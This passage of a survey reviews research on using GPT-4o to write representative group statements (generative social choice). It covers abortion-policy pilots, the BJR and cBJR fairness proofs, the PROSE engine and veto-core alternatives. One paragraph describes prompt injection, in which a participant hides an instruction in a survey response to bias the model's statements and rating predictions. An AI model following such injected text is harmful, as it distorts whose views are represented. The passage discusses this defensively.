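Another test imitated the second round of Process 1. It drew 80 of the 100 participants at random, 50 times, and each time looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. A single attempt came close to the maximum in about half of the cases, but some attempts failed badly. With four attempts from different groups, nearly every case came close to the maximum. This supports the decision to write many statements and keep the best, though the test again used only predicted ratings.

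### The second pilot: abortion policy

The second pilot showed the statements to real people and added the comparison that the first had lacked. Fish and colleagues recruited both samples online and balanced them by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Members of the generation sample spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey. The new rating scale had seven levels instead of five, from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". Most levels were favourable so that people could distinguish a statement they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail.

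Three of the five statements on the slate say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. They differ mainly in what they emphasize, such as political interference or privacy. The fourth says abortion should be illegal in most cases, and the fifth says it should not be used as birth control but should be allowed after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger.

This division fits the opinions in the generation sample. Fish and colleagues sorted its members by their favourite example statement, splitting ties. About 60 preferred one of the two that supported legal abortion, which corresponds to three statements out of five. Another 17 preferred restricting abortion to certain circumstances, and 15 preferred a ban. The remaining members, about eight, wanted abortion to be legal only in the first trimester. No statement on the slate expresses their view, but they are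 far fewer than the 20 people needed to claim one.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a slate from a single prompt containing all 100 people's answers. The validation sample rated all ten statements in random order. Within each slate, Fish and colleagues then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| Validation sample, second pilot (version 3) | Process 1 | Single prompt |
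|---|---|---|
| Own statement captures view "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating of own statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest objecting coalition found | 5 | 9 |

Both slates did well. The average rating over all people and all ten statements was only 2.74, so people were not approving of everything. Process 1 did slightly better at every level of the scale, with 84 people in the top two levels compared with 78 for the other process.

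That lead is small, and it rests on one slate from each method. GPT-4o writes something different each time, so another run could widen the gap or reverse it. The single prompt was also a weak baseline, because it asked for five different beliefs, each shared by as many people as possible, rather than for proportional representation. GPT-4o accordingly spread its statements across the range of opinion. Only two of the five supported broadly legal abortion, though about 60% of the generation sample held that view. A prompt asking for five statements, each representing a fifth of the participants, would have better tested whether Process 1 is worth the extra effort.

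Even if such a prompt did equally well, people could still follow how Process 1 arrived at its slate. Process 1 lists the 20 people each statement is meant to represent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the general point that plain prompting can also produce group statements, but an explicit rule commits the designers to a definite idea of representation and makes the result somewhat easier to interpret.

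### Did the slates satisfy BJR?

Nobody can test a slate against every possible text, so Fish and colleagues tested each slate against the statements on the other. For each statement, they looked for the largest group that could use it to object to the rival slate. A violation of BJR would take 20 people. The largest group against the Process 1 slate had five members, who considered a ban on abortion in all cases an exceptional match for their views. Nine people could object to the single-prompt slate on the basis of one statement for legal abortion, and a group of the same size could do so on the basis of another.

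This check covers only five of the possible alternative statements. GPT-4o wrote all five, so they may have the same gaps as the slate they were tested against. A statement written specifically for the dissatisfied people might attract many more of them than these five did.

However, the ratings rule out most objections, whatever alternative text is proposed. Only 16 people rated their Process 1 statement below "excellently", so no group of 20 could object at that level or any lower one. An objection would require 20 of the 46 people who rated their own statement below "exceptionally" to find the same text exceptional. For the single-prompt slate, 22 people were below "excellently", so an objection at that level is possible, but it would need 20 of those 22. The Process 1 slate may well satisfy BJR for the validation sample, but the data are not enough to confirm it.

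### Bias, manipulation and a final vote

In both pilots, the organizers had no reason to expect sabotage and nothing depended on the result. Fish and colleagues write in version 3 that the process is not ready for high-stakes use until someone addresses two problems.

A language model may be biased, misjudging certain groups or favouring certain viewpoints. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that ordinary summaries by 18 language models tended to under-represent minority positions. Process 1 offers some protection because people who already have a statement drop out, leaving the rest of the slate to those who remain. But it uses predicted ratings to decide who drops out. If GPT-4o wrongly predicts that members of a minority like the majority's statement, the process removes them as satisfied and never searches for a statement of their own.

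The other problem is manipulation. Participants' answers go into the prompts, so someone could hide an instruction to the model in a survey response (prompt injection). The design makes this harder than it would be with a single prompt, because each predicted rating uses only one person's answers. An attacker who gets a slanted statement written still can't directly change how the model predicts that others will rate it. But the statement is part of the prompt for every one of those predictions, so an instruction that ended up in its text could affect them all.

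Participants also cannot see why the model predicted a particular rating or chose a particular wording. Under the motto "trust, but verify", Fish and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require anyone to understand the model. After the process produces a slate, participants vote on its statements and on statements written by other participants. The organizers adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation of BJR. Otherwise, they run the process again or choose a fair slate from the statements that people have voted on. Even if the model's output were completely corrupted, the result would be no worse than that of a conventional process.

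The vote would take considerable effort. If 100 people each rated 100 statements by other participants and five from the slate, they would give 10,500 ratings, though methods like that of Halpern and colleagues can work with a fraction of the votes. The vote would also miss some unfair slates. A challenge succeeds only if a participant has written something that 20 people prefer to what they have from the slate, and in the tests with groups of four, participants' own statements usually had less common appeal than GPT-4o's. A slate that neglects a scattered minority could pass because none of its members had written a statement they could all support.

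## Does the guarantee survive model errors, length limits and other goals?

The proof for Process 1 assumes that a language model never misjudges a rating or misses a better statement, and GPT-4o did both in the pilots. Process 1 also fixes the number of statements but not their length, so a slate of five statements could run to several pages. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia address both problems in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. They prove how much the fairness guarantee weakens when the model's answers are wrong by a given amount, and they limit the total number of words in the slate instead of the number of statements.

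### A word budget

Let B be the number of words the slate may contain. Each of the n agents controls an equal share of B/n words, and agents can pool their shares to cover a statement's length. With 100 agents and 200 words, each agent controls two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 agents and a 10-word statement needs five.

The new condition, *cBJR*, is BJR with these prices. A balanced matching assigns each statement the number of agents needed to cover its price, and a coalition can object only if its members could cover the price of the statement they prefer. The common threshold works as before.

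Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the condition with nine people who share an opinion and one who holds the opposite. The budget is 100 words, and the slate has one ten-word statement for each side. Everyone fully agrees with one of the statements, so the slate satisfies the version of JR with costs. But half of the text expresses the view of a tenth of the people. The slate fails cBJR because a ten-word statement can represent only one person, which leaves eight people without a match. To satisfy cBJR, statements for the majority's opinion would have to fill 90 of the 100 words.

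Boehmer and colleagues also prove that cBJR implies a form of EJR, the older condition that adds up a person's ratings, under one extra assumption. For any two statements, there must be a third that is no longer than the two together and that everyone rates at least as highly as the sum of their ratings for the two. This fails on a rating scale with a maximum, because someone who rates two statements at 4 out of 6 would have to rate the third at least 8. The result therefore doesn't apply to ratings like those in the pilots or in Boehmer and colleagues' own experiments. They consider the assumption natural because anyone can join two texts end to end, but doing so meets only the length requirement on such a scale.

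### A process that tolerates errors

In Process 1, the generative query fixes the number of people and looks for the highest rating that so many of them would give. The new query does the reverse. It takes a group, a rating level ℓ and a maximum length, and asks for the statement within that length that the most people in the group would rate at ℓ or higher. The process then works down the scale:

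1. Start at the highest rating level, with all agents remaining.
2. Request a statement for this level and a given maximum length.
3. Use discriminative queries to count the remaining agents who rate it at this level or higher.
4. If there are enough of them to pay for the statement, add it to the slate and remove the agents who pay, starting with those who like it most.
5. Otherwise try another length, and when no length works, go down one level.

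Process 1 accepts whatever statement the generative query returns. Here a statement must first have enough support at the current level, so a poor answer requires another query but doesn't automatically use up part of the slate.

Four numbers describe how inexact the answers are:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- γ is the fraction of the best possible support that a returned statement is sure to have. If γ is 0.8 and some statement has 25 supporters, the query returns one with at least 20.
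- δ is how far below the requested level those supporters' ratings may lie.
- μ allows for a model that searches only among shorter statements. If μ is 0.9, the answer to a request for up to 50 words has to compete only with statements of up to 45. Boehmer and colleagues added this number because GPT-4o often used fewer words than it was allowed.

The process satisfies (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR (Theorem 3.2). A coalition can object only if every member rates their own statement more than 2β + δ below the common threshold and the coalition is at least 1/(γμ) times the size otherwise required. The process does not require the values of β, δ, γ or μ.

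Suppose that β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1, and that 20 people would normally be enough to claim a certain statement. A coalition now needs 20/0.8 = 25 people. If all 25 would rate the statement at 6, they can object only if each of them rates the statement assigned to them below 4.

The same numbers show where the factor of two comes from. While all 25 remain, some statement has 25 supporters at level 6, so a query for level 6 returns one that at least 20 people rate at 6. Their predicted ratings may be one point too low, but are still at least 5. At level 5, the process therefore finds enough supporters to add a statement, and it cannot go lower until a coalition member has left. The first member to leave has a predicted rating of at least 5 for their own statement. That prediction may be one point too high, so the true rating is at least 4.

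This argument works only if the process, at level 5, also repeats its queries for level 6. In general, it must repeat the queries for every higher level and try every length from one word to B. Boehmer and colleagues also analyse a reduced version that uses one level per query and tries fewer lengths. It keeps its guarantee when γ is the only source of error. But if predicted ratings can also be wrong, the predictions may place all of a statement's real supporters just below the level, and the reduced version can end with a slate that everybody gives the lowest rating.

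β must bound the error of every prediction, so the average error from the pilots can't be used for it. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single error of three points makes 2β equal to 6. No objection is then possible by definition, so the guarantee is trivial. The mean error in the second pilot was 0.93, so errors of three points probably occurred.

In simulations, violations of exact cBJR were much smaller on average than Theorem 3.2 allows. Boehmer and colleagues created 100 random cases with 60 agents each, computed the exact answer to every query and then added errors. Ratings could range over 20 points. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, the full process violated exact cBJR in 45 cases and the cheaper version did in 65. With β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, nearly every slate violated it. Fairness therefore declined gradually, but the decline began with quite small errors.

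### Could a better process do more?

The guarantee does not survive errors in ratings. Theorem 3.3 shows that no process can guarantee anything better than 2β + δ, even if all statements are equally long and the generative query has no other faults. For example, when β = 1, a discriminative query may return 2 whether a person's true rating is 1 or 3. The process then cannot distinguish a statement that its intended audience likes from one that nobody likes.

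For errors in support, there is a small gap between the group size Theorem 3.2 protects and the size that no process can always protect. With 100 people, five statements of equal length and γ = 0.8, the query may return a statement with 16 supporters when one with 20 exists. As in the proof of Proposition 3, five such statements can miss 20 people who all approve of another one. No process can therefore protect every group of 20, while Theorem 3.2 protects groups of 25.

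Boehmer and colleagues can close this gap when all statements have the same length. Their modified process accepts a statement with 16 supporters instead of 20 and removes only those 16. After five rounds, 20 people remain, so any group of 21 must have lost at least one member. But the organizers need to know γ to set the lower requirement, and nobody knows γ for a real language model. The modification matters less for slates with many statements, because the theoretical limit approaches 1/γ anyway.

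### PROSE

The practical version, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), uses GPT-4o for both queries. It needs only some text from each person, whereas the pilots relied on long surveys with example ratings. Boehmer and colleagues ran it on four datasets. Three contain 80 online drug reviews each and have a budget of 160 words. Two of these are about a birth control pill and one is about an obesity drug. In the balanced birth control set, every star rating from 1 to 10 appears equally often, while the imbalanced set has only extreme and middling ratings. The fourth contains comments by 41 people from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and has a budget of 164 words.

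They compared PROSE with four simpler methods. The first two prompted GPT-4o, one with only the topic and the other with everybody's text as well. The third sorted people into clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster. The fourth used PROSE's queries to choose five statements of unlimited length, much as Process 1 would. The table gives people's mean predicted rating of their own statement, from 1 to 6, followed by the percentage of sampled alternatives that revealed a violation of cBJR.

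| Method | Birth control, balanced | Birth control, imbalanced | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 / 19% | 3.87 / 14% | 3.39 / 10% | 3.54 / 5% |
| Five statements, any length | 3.05 / 31% | 3.11 / 34% | 3.20 / 20% | 2.76 / 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14 / 30% | 3.28 / 23% | 3.02 / 17% | 2.79 / 37% |
| Prompt with everybody's text | 2.76 / 65% | 3.10 / 36% | 2.75 / 39% | 3.06 / 13% |
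| Prompt with the topic only | 2.58 / 68% | 2.77 / 41% | 3.15 / 19% | 2.54 / 32% |

PROSE has the highest mean and the fewest violations on every dataset. Its lead in the mean is statistically significant at the 5% level in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions concern the obesity drug, where p is 0.224 against the five long statements and 0.053 against the prompt that contained no reviews. A single violation breaks cBJR, so by these scores none of the PROSE slates fully satisfies it, at least with the matching PROSE produced. Theorem 3.2 wouldn't have covered these slates anyway, because PROSE was limited to 12 or 17 different lengths to save money.

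A separate GPT-4o prompt, which reasoned step by step before scoring, rated these slates in place of the reviewers and residents. No human rated any of them. Boehmer and colleagues checked both this prompt and PROSE's own discriminative query with a fairly easy test on 51 Polis users. For 84% of the users, each method gave a higher average score to five comments the person had voted for than to five they had voted against. The size of this difference for each person barely correlated between the two methods (0.13). Boehmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluation was independent of PROSE, but it may also mean that the individual scores are noisy.

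The test for violations favours PROSE, because the 100 sampled alternatives came from statements that PROSE had generated during its run and could already have added if they attracted enough support. The comparison of means, however, favours the two prompts, because people were matched to the prompts' statements using the evaluation scores themselves. Matching people to PROSE's statements in the same way would typically raise its mean by about 15%.

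The slates are choppy. The one for Bowling Green has 19 statements of four to 12 words, six of them about traffic. At four words per person, each statement represents only one to three people. The balanced birth control slate includes both the statement that the pill "works well after initial side effects settle down" and the statement that it "works well after initial side effects subside." Boehmer and colleagues attribute this to how the process moves down the scale. A long statement narrowly misses the support it needs at a high level, and then a short one takes a few of its supporters. By the time the level drops, too few are left for the long one to be included.

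Residents with many separate concerns may still be better served by many short statements than by a few long ones. With only five statements for Bowling Green, one had to cover fountains, parking, rental housing, schools, animal welfare and homelessness. But a policymaker who reads "Fund arts education now" doesn't learn why residents want it, and 19 such statements are no easier to remember than five developed viewpoints.

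### One statement for everyone

A slate can represent a minority without anyone compromising, because the minority gets a statement of its own. But some groups need a single text they can all accept. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for such a text using the *proportional veto core*, a condition the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

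Their version starts from a probability for every possible statement, such as the probability that a language model will write it in response to a fixed prompt. A coalition of 30% of the people can block a statement if every member prefers the same set of other statements to it and that set has a total probability above 70%. In general, a coalition with a share t of the people needs alternatives with a total probability above 1 − t + ε, where ε is a margin that makes blocking harder. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest ε at which it belongs to the core. It measures how far the statement is from common ground, and 0 is the best value.

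Minorities can therefore rule out the options they like least, but can't impose their favorites. Chooi and colleagues contrast this with the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. That system uses a group's written opinions to sample 16 possible group statements from a language model. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze voting rule picks a winner. The members themselves then rank four winners produced this way, and the Schulze rule picks one of the four. Members' views moved closer together in groups that used the system.

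However, Schulze follows majorities. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and 51% of the group slightly prefer the insult. Schulze selects it. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% that prefers the neutral summaries can block it, because those summaries make up 99% of the probability. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the final statements on average, while the veto core gives minorities a guarantee in each case. How much they can block depends on which statements the model tends to write, so whoever chooses the model and the prompt has some power over the result.

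The queries are much simpler than in generative social choice. A generative query draws a random statement from the model, and a discriminative query asks one person for their least favourite statement in a set. The algorithm draws a batch of statements, then repeatedly picks a random person and deletes that person's least favourite until one statement is left. The number of queries grows roughly with 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements. A batch of 30 would contain a suitable statement with the same confidence, so nearly all the effort goes into identifying it.

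Far smaller batches worked in their experiments, where GPT-5 mini simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote a statement for each. The voting rules were given only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto-based rule chose statements with a mean critical ε of 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for Schulze. Picking the statement with the most first choices gave 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 from picking one at random. Schulze therefore did only slightly worse than the veto-based rule in these simulations.

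The differences were larger when a language model wrote the common-ground statement itself and all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, its statements had a mean critical ε of 0.2775 when given only the topic and 0.1065 when given descriptions of 20 voters, compared with 0.0013 for the veto-based rule. Generative social choice may have the same problem, because its generative query relies on a model to write for whatever group it is given, including groups whose views differ from the model's usual output.

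Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that generative social choice relies on a model to maximize an objective and assumes that it succeeds, which gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda. Theorem 3.2 partly answers this objection because it allows for imperfect maximization. But γ limits only how many supporters a statement may lose, not which ones, so the same minority could lose out in every consultation.

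Their alternative builds fairness into the writing, one token at a time. A model prompted with a person's opinion assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities serve as that person's preferences. Blair and Larson can guarantee proportional fairness for a lottery over statements, but not for any single statement drawn from it. To produce a single statement, they search for the one that is best for the least satisfied person. In three test cases, the statements found this way scored better than the Habermas Machine's, but the scores came from the same kind of model probabilities that guided the search. Those probabilities are a rough guide to what people think. When Blair and Larson compared them with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, collected by Fish and colleagues, the correlation was "somewhat low" even with each person's full opinion in the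 prompt.

### Choosing people instead of writing statements

Kraiczy and colleagues do not use the generative query, because it is too slow for *simulation-augmented generation*, in which a chatbot consults simulated people before each reply. For each contentious question, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service, the task is to choose k people out of perhaps a thousand whose responses will represent the rest.

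Their condition, mPJR+, resembles PJR more than BJR. With 1,000 people and ten selected responses, a group of 200 is entitled to two. If all 200 would rate some unselected response at a certain level or higher, at least two selected responses must each be rated at least that highly by someone in the group. Large groups thus get several responses, but the condition doesn't require a balanced matching. The unselected response must also come from the simulated people, while BJR allows any text. This restriction makes the method fast enough because it doesn't have to search for the best possible statement.

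A small model first predicts roughly where each response would lie in a space of opinions, which avoids generating a thousand responses to choose ten. Kraiczy and colleagues tested this on 310 participants in a discussion of US campus protests and on Reddit users who give personal advice. For every k from three to ten, their method satisfied mPJR+ more often than standard clustering or random choice did. It succeeded less often as k grew, perhaps because smaller groups then have a claim to a response and prediction errors affect them more. The tests measured how well the chosen responses represent the other simulated responses, not how well they represent the views of the real participants.
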